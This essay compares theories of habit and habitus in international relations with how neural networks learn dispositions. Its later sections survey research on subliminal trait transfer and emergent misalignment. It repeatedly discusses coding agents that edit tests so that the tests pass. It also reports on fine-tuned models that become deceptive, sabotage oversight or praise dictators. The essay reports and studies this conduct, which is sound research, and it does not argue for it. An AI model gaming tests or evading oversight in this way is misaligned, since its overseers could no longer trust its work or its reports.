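Hopf first distinguished habits from norms in a 2002 book on Soviet and Russian foreign policy. As Pouliot quotes him, norms generally take the form "in circumstances X, one should do Y", and habits the form "in circumstances X, action Y follows". Suppose an official stands up whenever the minister enters. He may stand because he thinks he should, or he may do it out of habit, without considering whether he should. One could tell which by having the minister ask everyone to stay seated, because an official following a norm would stay in his chair, while one acting from habit would start to rise and then sit down again.

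Hopf (2010), in *The logic of habit in international relations*, develops this remark into a full logic of action. He argues that habit excludes rationality, agency and uncertainty. A person acting from habit doesn't weigh consequences, choose among alternatives, or doubt what kind of situation they are in.

Excluding uncertainty matters most for Hopf's field, because the standard account of the "security dilemma" depends on uncertainty. In that account, a government can't tell whether its neighbour is buying tanks for defence or attack. It buys its own tanks to be safe, which alarms the neighbour, and both end up less secure although neither wanted a war. If each government knew that the other only wanted security, there would be no dilemma.

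Under the logic of habit, the officials have no such doubt. They already perceive the neighbour as an enemy or a friend, so the tanks look threatening or harmless. A long rivalry can then continue because both sides are sure of each other's hostility. An offer to withdraw troops would lead a calculating government to revise its estimate, but to these rivals it looks like a trick. Cooperation can be just as persistent. Allies go on sharing intelligence after the threat that brought them together has gone, and don't check very carefully whether the other side is keeping its part of the bargain.

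These predictions are bolder than Pouliot's. They would fail if rivals regularly became less hostile as soon as they received credible good news, or if allies reconsidered their alliances whenever their interests shifted.

### Habit and habitus

Pouliot calls Hopf's formula a major step, and uses it in his own table. He still has three objections to the 2002 version.

One difference between Pouliot and Hopf concerns where habits come from. In Pouliot's reading, Hopf separates the selection of a norm from its application, which implies that people first reflect on a norm and only later follow it by habit. Pouliot wants know-how that is unreflective from start to finish. Habits can form in both ways. A learner driver repeats "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" and ten years later checks the mirror without thinking. The same person has probably never heard the rule about adjective order that makes "red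 big bus" sound wrong. Pouliot himself says only that people generally learn practical knowledge tacitly, which allows for exceptions.

Networks can also acquire dispositions by either route. They learn most patterns in pretraining, without anyone stating them. But engineers can also put a written rule in the prompt, collect the network's answers, and then train it to give the same answers without the rule, so that the instruction becomes part of the weights. The objection therefore distinguishes two ways of learning dispositions but doesn't show that the resulting dispositions work differently.

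Pouliot's complaint that habit only repeats goes deeper. Habit and habitus both come from past experience, but he describes habit as strictly iterative and habitus as adaptive, because what a person does depends on how their dispositions meet the field. One can write the difference as two kinds of function:

$$h: C \to A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_H(a \mid s, f)$$

Here $C$ is the set of familiar situations, and the habit $h$ assigns one action in $A$ to each of them and is undefined elsewhere. The habitus $\pi_H$ gives a probability for every action $a$ in any situation $s$ and field $f$, including situations the person has never met.

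A network's policy has the second form by construction, since the network returns probabilities for any input. It could still behave like the first, with fixed responses to cues from training and near-nonsense for other inputs. Its behavior in new situations would help show which description fits. A coding agent with a habit of altering tests would keep altering tests, while one with something more like a habitus would also find other ways to pass without earning it. The agents that Zhong and colleagues studied did cheat in several ways.

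Pouliot relies on Frédéric Mérand's study of the European Union's security and defence policy to show that practical sense improvises. After dozens of interviews, Mérand concluded that officials had tried whatever was to hand, kept what worked, and ended up with something quite different from what they had planned. This counts against strict repetition, but it is poor evidence for tacit know-how, because trying something, noticing that it fails and trying something else is also a good description of thinking.

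Pouliot's remaining objection is that Hopf treated the distinction between habit and appropriateness as only methodological, as advice to look for conformity in what people leave unsaid. Pouliot holds that practical knowledge is a different kind of thing from norm-following and deserves its own place in social theory. The dispute affects how we should expect people to act when a norm changes. If the distinction is only methodological, the official who stands up may still be obeying a norm he finds too obvious to mention, in which case he will stay seated once the norm changes. If habit is a separate cause, he will start to rise even after the norm has changed.

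Hopf's 2010 article answers this last objection, since a logic that excludes agency can't be a mere reading technique. He doesn't change his position on repetition, and by denying agency to people acting from habit, he accepts what Pouliot objected to and makes it the theory's main claim. The article leaves open how habits originate, because a response that involves no choice now may have begun as a rule that someone once thought about. The later version is therefore more consistent than the earlier one, and further from habitus.

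Some critics think that Pouliot and Hopf go too far. *Acting Rationally Without Really Thinking*, an article by Holmes and Traven (2015), calls practice theory and the logic of habit too structural and "insufficiently cognitive". *Habit, Habitus and Conscientious Reflection*, a 2023 chapter, draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that habits are useful only if people can improvise when their habits lead to results they don't want. The chapter blames the poor response to the crises in Syria and Myanmar partly on an unexamined Western habit of promoting democracy.

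Dewey's condition is a problem for Hopf. A person without agency can't notice that a habit has misfired and correct it, so some other logic has to take over, and Hopf needs to specify when. Pouliot has an easier reply. In *La logique du praticable dans le rétroviseur* (Pouliot 2017), he says that he never denied that people reflect and only draws attention to the unspoken underpinnings of reflection. Elsewhere he says that practical sense is how people know when to calculate and when to follow a norm. But his theory then rules out less, because it can attribute an official's behavior to practical sense whether she acts without thinking or stops to think.

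### The psychology behind the theories

Pouliot supplements his philosophical support with psychological theories that divide the mind into two systems. He cites Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, which distinguishes a fast, automatic, intuitive mode from a slow, controlled one, and takes the names "system 1" and "system 2" from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. He also draws on Seymour Epstein's work to list ten contrasts between the systems. For example, system 1 is holistic, associative, quick, tied to context, slow to change and experienced as self-evidently right, while system 2 is analytic, logical, slower, general, quick to change and in need of justification.

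Psychologists disagree about whether these features come in two bundles. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that there was little evidence that they do, and everyday counterexamples are easy to find. Most adults can answer "56" to seven times eight instantly and effortlessly, yet the answer is abstract, general, and learned from a table at school. Stanovich has defended a weaker version, in which only a few features, such as whether a process needs working memory, define the two types, and the other features often but not always accompany them.

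Pouliot needs the stronger version. His table also links several features, so that automatic knowledge is also tacit and learned by doing. In a footnote he contrasts native speakers, who conjugate verbs without thinking, with foreign learners, who need conjugation tables. But a foreigner who has lived in Paris for twenty years no longer needs them either. She learned French verbs from explicit rules and now conjugates them automatically, which is the route Pouliot criticised Hopf for describing.

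Pouliot also reports the view in Kahneman's lecture that intuitive judgements work with concepts and can be evoked by language. An intuition may therefore be automatic and still involve a representation. This weakens the inference that a diplomat who didn't deliberate acted from know-how without representations. Similarly, an agent that edits a test without writing out any reasoning may still represent the result it is going to get.

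The failed replications of "social priming" are a separate matter. In the best-known experiment, from 1996, Bargh and two colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida", and found that the students then walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012 a Belgian team timed the walk with infrared sensors and couldn't reproduce the effect. Other priming results have since failed to replicate too.

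Pouliot cites none of this work, so the failed replications don't affect his argument. Hopf's argument is closer to the priming research, because he draws on neurocognitive psychology to explain habit, and priming researchers also claimed that situations set off behaviour without people noticing. But Hopf's officials have responded to the same rival in the same way for years, whereas the students had never practised walking slowly at the word "Florida". The failed replications count against the idea that a passing cue can trigger behaviour nobody has rehearsed. Outcome devaluation experiments test much more directly whether a well-rehearsed response continues after it stops serving its purpose. In these, experimenters make the reward worthless and see whether the trained action continues.

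## How dispositions are acquired by imitation and correction

A theory that explains action by dispositions needs to explain where they come from. Hopf says little about this, and Pouliot mostly borrows from Bourdieu. In Bourdieu's account, children grow up among people who already have a habitus. They copy how these people sit, eat and answer their elders, and get a laugh or a frown when they do it wrong. Nobody has to put into words what the child is learning. Neural networks also learn from examples and scores, but we can write down exactly what a single example or correction changes in them.

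### Ryle's chess players

Pouliot took his example of a child learning chess from Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which describes two ways a boy might learn the game. In the first, he memorizes the rules, goes over them during his first few games, and soon plays without thinking of them. He may even forget how to state them. In the second, which Pouliot uses, the boy never hears a rule but ends up playing just as correctly.

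For Ryle, a boy knows how to play chess if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. A boy who can only recite the rules doesn't know how to play. The protest shows that the boy has learned to judge moves as well as make them. Bourdieu's "matrix" of perceptions and appreciations is also used for both judging and acting.

Ryle also distinguishes drill from training, which anticipates Pouliot's disagreement with Hopf. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until they are automatic, and each performance replicates the last. Training in map-reading includes some drill, but criticism and example also develop the soldier's judgement, and he goes on learning each time he reads a map. Networks fit neither category neatly. During training, each batch of attempts changes the weights and so changes later attempts. After release the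 weights usually stay fixed, and a coding agent benefits from its last error only while the error message remains in its input.

Ryle's example of a boy who learns without ever hearing a rule is hypothetical, but Ryle thinks everyone learned hide-and-seek and elementary grammar the same way. He relies on common experience and reports no experiments.

### Reber's letter strings

Reber, whom Pouliot cites as evidence, published experiments on this kind of learning in 1967. He made an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter along the way produces a grammatical string. The strings have no meaning, and rearranging their letters usually makes them ungrammatical.

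Reber had one group of students memorise grammatical strings while another group memorised random strings of the same letters. He didn't mention a grammar to either group. Both groups made similar numbers of errors at first, but the students with grammatical strings soon made far fewer. In a further experiment, students memorised some grammatical strings before Reber told them that the strings followed rules. He then asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They got nearly 80% right, where guessing would give 50%, but could say little about the rules.

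Reber concluded that the students had unconsciously absorbed the abstract structure of the grammar. Other psychologists have disputed both "unconsciously" and "abstract".

Donelson Dulany and two colleagues (1984) had students mark the letters they thought made each string right or wrong. The marked letters, treated as rules, accounted for the students' judgements very well, so the students may have been following conscious but patchy rules. Reber and his colleagues replied that people told to mark letters will mark some, whether or not those letters guided their judgement.

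Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau (1990) questioned whether people learn the abstract structure. They showed some participants only pairs of letters taken from the strings, and these participants later judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied the strings themselves. Knowing which letters go together is much less than knowing a grammar. But people still do somewhat better than chance when the experimenter replaces all the letters and keeps the grammar. Knowledge of particular pairs can't explain that, though noticing where letters repeat might.

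Reber's work therefore offers less support than Pouliot wanted, since the students' knowledge may have been partly conscious and rather shallow. But the students did learn to judge new cases from examples, without anyone teaching them a rule, which is all the dispositional model requires of acquisition.

A network can learn the task too. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained a small network to predict the next letter in strings from a grammar of Reber's type. It learned to accept legal strings and reject illegal ones, although nobody had given it the diagram. Pretraining a language model is the same kind of prediction exercise on a much larger scale.

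### Anthropologists and neural networks

Anthropologists soon noticed this research, which belonged to connectionism, an approach that models the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Maurice Bloch argued in 1991 that people can't be storing most of their cultural knowledge as sentences, because they use it too quickly. He gave the example of a farmer in Madagascar who can tell almost at a glance whether a patch of forest would make a good field. The judgement depends on the vegetation, the slope, the soil and much else, and a network can weigh all of these at once. In a 1995 history of cognitive anthropology, Roy D'Andrade wanted models of the mind to keep step-by-step processing of symbols alongside networks.

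Strauss and Quinn give the fullest theory of this kind in *A Cognitive Theory of Cultural Meaning*. Their chapter *Schema theory and connectionism* (1998) describes two beer commercials, one set at a party of attractive, well-mannered people around thirty, the other among potbellied lumberjacks joking loudly. Most readers will guess that the first beer costs more and that the lumberjacks are men, probably in flannel shirts, although the description includes none of this. Such details are supplied by learned structures that Strauss and Quinn call schemas, and they hold that people come to share schemas through similar experiences.

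Bourdieu left the mechanism of habitus vague, and neural networks provide one. Their connections strengthen with repeated experience, and they can respond to new situations because they can complete partial patterns.

Lizardo (2012), in *Embodied Culture as Procedure*, goes further and denies that people take in cultural content at all. Lizardo argues that when people fluently answer an interviewer's question about their opinions, they construct the answer on the spot, using skills that contain no statements, rather than retrieving a stored opinion. On this view, growing up in a culture makes lasting changes to a person by building up procedures.

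This is partly true of neural networks. A language model's weights contain no list of sentences, and the model constructs each answer anew. But some models can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, so a system that stores only procedures can still behave as if it had stored the content.

This literature calls for some caution as evidence about neural networks, because Bloch, Strauss and Quinn modelled human culture partly on them. It isn't surprising, then, that neural networks resemble culture as these writers describe it. Ryle and Bourdieu provide better evidence, since *The Concept of Mind* and *Outline* both appeared well before the connectionist revival of the 1980s.

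### What one example or one correction changes

Ryle's boy has two sources of information, other people's moves and their reactions to his own. Training has a formula for each.

Write $\theta$ for the weights of a network and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. In imitation, a demonstrator in situation $s$ does $d$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that action:

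$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(d \mid s)$$

The loss is 0 if the network was certain of $d$, about 0.69 if it gave $d$ a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. A step of gradient descent changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d \mid s)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the list of slopes for each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Pretraining and fine-tuning both work this way, with the next piece of text as the demonstrated action.

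In reinforcement learning, the network samples an action $a$ from its own probabilities and receives a reward $R$. The simplest policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$$

This is the imitation step multiplied by the reward.

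For a worked example, take a network with two possible actions and only two weights, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which give the first action the probability

$$\pi(1) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}$$

Both weights start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The learning rate is 1. Suppose a demonstrator takes the first action. The slope of $\log \pi(1)$ is $1 - \pi(1) = 0.5$ with respect to $z_1$ and $-\pi(2) = -0.5$ with respect to $z_2$. The weights therefore move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of the first action rises to

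$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

If the network instead samples the first action itself and receives a reward of +1, the calculation is the same, and the probability again rises to 0.73. A reward of −1 reverses both changes and lowers the probability to 0.27.

Nobody could tell from the new weights alone whether the network had copied someone or had tried the action and been rewarded. If the coding agent with the failing test is rewarded for editing the test, the effect is the same as if it had been trained on a demonstration by a programmer who edits tests.

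With more actions to choose from, praise and blame are no longer symmetric. Suppose the network starts by giving each of White's twenty legal first moves in chess a probability of 0.05.

| Update for one action | Its probability, out of 2 actions | Its probability, out of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Demonstration, or reward +1 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Reward −1 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

After the penalty, each of the other nineteen moves has a probability of about 0.052, barely more than before. The network has learned to avoid one move but has learned almost nothing about what to play instead. A demonstration is much more informative if the demonstrator plays well.

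Reinforcement also differs from imitation in that the network picks the action itself. A network can't be rewarded for an action it never takes, and it will practically never take one to which it gives a probability of one in a billion. A demonstration can still raise the probability of such an action. This is one reason developers usually train language models on text before reinforcing them. A network that produced random characters would practically never write a program that passed a test.

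Many practical methods subtract the average reward from $R$, so an action changes the weights only if its reward is above or below average. Once an agent passes every test, further passes no longer change its weights.

### Reward as a cause of dispositions

Averaged over the actions the network might sample, the policy-gradient step points towards higher expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\big]$$

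It's fair to call the training procedure a maximizer, at least a local, step-by-step one. Many people infer that the trained network must itself want reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that inference for policy-gradient methods. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot had no thoughts about the button for the press to strengthen. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

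Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task when it could have only one. He expects that reinforcement learning won't generally produce such agents. One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it, so if the robot always works in a blue room, one could equally expect it to pursue blue walls.

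The reply about evolution works. It shows that selecting for something needn't produce agents that pursue it, though it doesn't show that they never will. Turner's argument about the blue walls is less convincing, because it covers only the case where the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal. Coding agents often train on flawed tests, where any code that passes earns reward and a correct solution sometimes doesn't. Training will therefore favour a disposition to make tests pass over one to solve problems. A disposition to make tests pass is closer to pursuing reward than a disposition to pick up trash is, even if the agent has no concept of the number the training program computes.

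Turner also grants that reward can become the target. If an agent already acts for the sake of reward, reward strengthens that way of deciding too. His robot doesn't know about its button at first, but a language model has read a great deal about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse that case.

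The essay supports the comparison with Bourdieu's man of honour, since reward can explain why a disposition exists without appearing among the agent's reasons. But it doesn't establish that a trained network works by simple dispositions. The training update makes an action more likely through whatever computation produced it. In one network, that might be a direct link from "failing test" to "edit the file". Another network might predict the result of each edit and pick the best, and the same update formula would then strengthen its predictions or its habit of relying on them. Some networks do learn to plan.

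### Stephen Turner's objection

The formulas describe a single learner, while Bourdieu's and Pouliot's accounts require a group of people who share a practice. The philosopher of social science Stephen Turner attacked the step from individual learning to shared practice in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994).

According to Kilpinen's *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, Turner argues that a shared practice would have to pass from person to person, and that no sensible causal account explains how the same internal thing could get from one head into another. A learner can observe only what other people do and how they react. Ryle's two boys make the same moves on the board after quite different histories, and those moves give us no reason to think that the boys have the same thing inside. Turner concludes that people have only individual habits, and that when these lead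 to similar conduct, theorists invent a hidden common object, such as a tradition or a habitus, to explain the similarity.

Kilpinen replies to Turner on behalf of pragmatism, the American tradition of Charles Peirce and John Dewey. He thinks Turner's concept of habit is too narrow, because for pragmatists habits involve thought and people can become aware of them. Practices made up of such habits would be less redundant than Turner supposes. Kilpinen may be right about what habits are, but his reply does not solve the copying problem.

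Lizardo argues that people think culture must be transmitted because they treat it as content that has to arrive in the same format in which it left. If experience instead builds skills in each person, nothing needs to be transmitted. He therefore accepts most of the objection, giving up the claim that people end up with identical contents but keeping the claim that culture changes them deeply.

Two learners can have the "same" disposition, in the sense of responding identically to every situation, without sharing its internal form. For example, swapping two units within a layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Turner's objection applies to the internal form and has less force against the shared function, which learners could reach separately if they trained on similar examples.

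### Subliminal learning

Researchers can also test whether one network passes on a disposition that nobody can see in its behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model in its prompt that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before.

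Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They collected 30,000 answers from each prompted teacher and kept 10,000 for training. They also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the prompt, so any difference between the two students must come from the teacher's prompt, through the numbers.

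With the Chinese model Qwen, the student of a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him as its preferred politician in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's number lists from the control lists. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and the European model Ministral showed almost no effect.

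Preferences can pass through text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports on student models trained on a biased teacher's paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when its content contradicted the preference. The students seem to pick up something from how the teacher writes, regardless of the subject.

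Here a disposition passes from one system to another through behaviour that doesn't display it, which at first sight is what Stephen Turner said couldn't happen.

### Why a common starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation that depends on teacher and student starting out alike. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$ and that training then moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For an arbitrary input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

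$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

(with a constant absorbed into $\eta$), and therefore

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights never move against the change in the teacher's weights, and they move partly in the same direction unless the two models' outputs already agree. This holds for any input, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights, the guarantee no longer holds because its matrix of slopes is different.

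*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has some extra outputs that nobody trains. A student network learns to reproduce only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. If the student started with the teacher's initial weights, it becomes fairly good at recognising digits, even though it never receives a picture of a digit, a label or the teacher's digit predictions.

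The derivation covers one small training step by a student with full access to the teacher's outputs. Language-model students take many steps, usually on sampled text, and many of their teachers get the trait from a prompt alone, with no change in weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this more realistic case in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They scored each number list by how much more probable the biased prompt made it, then measured how far training moved the student in the direction of the trait. The correlation between score and movement was between 0.05 and 0.27 for single updates, and between 0.77 and 0.85 after 200 updates. Part of this increase comes from averaging, because the later figure compares ten groups of examples and the earlier one compares a thousand single examples. Still, as one would expect of habituation, hardly any single example does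 much, and the preference builds up over many.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between owls and numbers is meaningful or accidental. An example of a meaningful link is that a model might associate cats with nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful links and add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. So transfer probably depends to a large extent on quirks that teacher and student share and other models lack.

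A shared starting point helped but was not strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models, some with the same random initial weights and some with the same order of pretraining data. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much that probability had risen in these students.

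| What teacher and student shared | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually tiny. In another model family, OLMo, gains were again largest when both models were the same, but models that shared only their initial weights gained no more than models that shared only their pretraining corpus.

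When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But the signal is less hidden in that set-up, because the probabilities include those for animal words. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, removing the animal names greatly reduced the transfer.

### What the student actually acquires

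Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. In their experiments the effect was strongest for add-ons of middling size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, though it may well make the effect stronger.

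Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends on context. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the standard prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. This fits the dispositional model, in which situations trigger responses, but the student's response depends much more on its cue than anything Bourdieu would call a habitus.

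The student also does not always acquire the teacher's exact preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured gains across families of colours, animals and cities. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Related traits tended to rise together, so the student often acquires an inclination close to the teacher's.

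Researchers can also look inside the student, which they can't do with Ryle's boys. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the teacher's preference to a single direction in its internal activity. When they removed that direction while the teacher generated its data, almost nothing passed to the student. Adding the direction to an unprompted model was enough to produce the transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned direction of its own, which comes close to reproducing "the same internal thing".

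Hadley and Gultepe's results are more mixed. They gave some teachers a preference by adding a direction to their activity and others by a prompt. Students of the first group reproduced the added direction at the same layer where it had been added. A student of a prompted teacher showed no match with that direction, although its preference had changed at least as much. The two teams didn't measure the same direction, so their findings may be compatible. But Hadley and Gultepe have produced the case Stephen Turner described, in which two students behave alike but differ internally.

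Turner's claim that no causal process could copy a hidden disposition is therefore too strong, since something close to copying can happen between two copies of one network. The claim is still almost as strong an objection to theories of human practice, because no two people start from the same pretrained brain, and dispositions barely transfer through numbers between networks that share neither initial weights nor data order. Bourdieu would do better to rely on his other explanation, that people who grow up in similar conditions go through similar training. They may then act alike even though their internal arrangements differ.

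## Whether dispositions carry over to new situations

Similar training might make people act alike only in the situations they trained for. That would be enough for Hopf's habits, which only repeat, but Bourdieu's habitus should also produce appropriate behavior in situations a person has never faced.

Two kinds of experiment can separate these possibilities in a network. In one, researchers train the network on a narrow task and then test it in situations that look nothing like the task. If $\theta$ stands for the weights before this training and $\theta'$ for the weights after it, the transfer of some kind of conduct $b$ to a situation $s$ is

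$$T_b(s) = \pi_{\theta'}(b \mid s) - \pi_\theta(b \mid s)$$

If training has produced only a habit, the network should show almost no transfer when the trained cues are missing. Something like a habitus should clearly transfer even to quite different situations, and the network's new behavior there should resemble the old in style.

The other experiment keeps the cues but changes what the situation requires. For instance, researchers change a word or two in a famous riddle so that it has a different answer. A network with only a habit will still give the original answer.

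### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. When they then asked the network about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes, although none of the examples concerned either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly harmful and contrary to what the developers wanted.

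The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the team had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The lower figure probably better reflects how the network behaved in general.

Betley's team also ran a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. Networks trained on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. This is hard to explain with a simple theory of habit, because both sets of networks were trained to give the same responses. The difference was that code that cheated the user in the original experiment served as teaching material in the control.

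Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the control by what each example implies about the speaker. They think that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. One can write the idea as a comparison between a malicious programmer $m$ and a conscientious one $c$, given a request $x$ and an answer $y$:

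$$\frac{P(m \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, m)}{P(y \mid x, c)} \cdot \frac{P(m)}{P(c)}$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into half of the programs people ask for, and a conscientious one into one program in a hundred. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a hole, both programmers will write one nearly every time, so the odds barely change. The numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't calculate this, but Marks and colleagues expect training to have a similar effect. They mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. This is close to what Bourdieu meant by a style that runs through unrelated activities.

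The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers, but not the correct ones, caused broad misalignment. One network trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

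In these experiments a language model had written the bad answers, so the trained network might have picked up a hidden trait from that model, as in subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for answering wrongly, and misalignment appeared there too. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, they suggested that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

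The evidence is divided on whether the coding agent that edits its tests will also misbehave in other situations. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which similar cheating led to broad misalignment, including in a developer's production training. A disposition to edit tests therefore probably makes some other bad conduct more likely, but how much may depend on details of the training.

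### How general the effect is

Domingues and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, with eight openly available models and 13 sets of fine-tuning data. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, they scored the change as

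$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now shows the behaviour every time.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two newest models changed least, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B at 0.001. These low scores are not enough to show that newer models avoid the problem, because Gemma still scored 0.425 on deception and Qwen's unusual architecture may have kept the fine-tuning add-on from reaching much of the network. Ministral's high score is also uncertain, because the model lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability and some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

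Averaged over the eight models, the original method of fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, though it increased discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. Fine-tuning on bad answers in other subjects had much larger effects, so the general finding holds even though its best-known example did not replicate well across these models.

The evidence from the security-class control is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Nadaf repeated the control with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, but in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. If anything, this is the reverse of the original result. Nadaf did find a difference in the expected direction in the first training step, which pushed harder towards misaligned answers when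 the code had no innocent purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common. A model may have to be larger than this one to be sensitive to the purpose of an act. Until someone shows that, the claim that networks generalise from what an act means rests mainly on results from GPT-4o.

### Persona vectors

The connection between faulty code and dictators is still puzzling. Several teams have looked for it in a network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text.

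Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the pattern of activations that goes with a character trait. An automatic procedure writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and then subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

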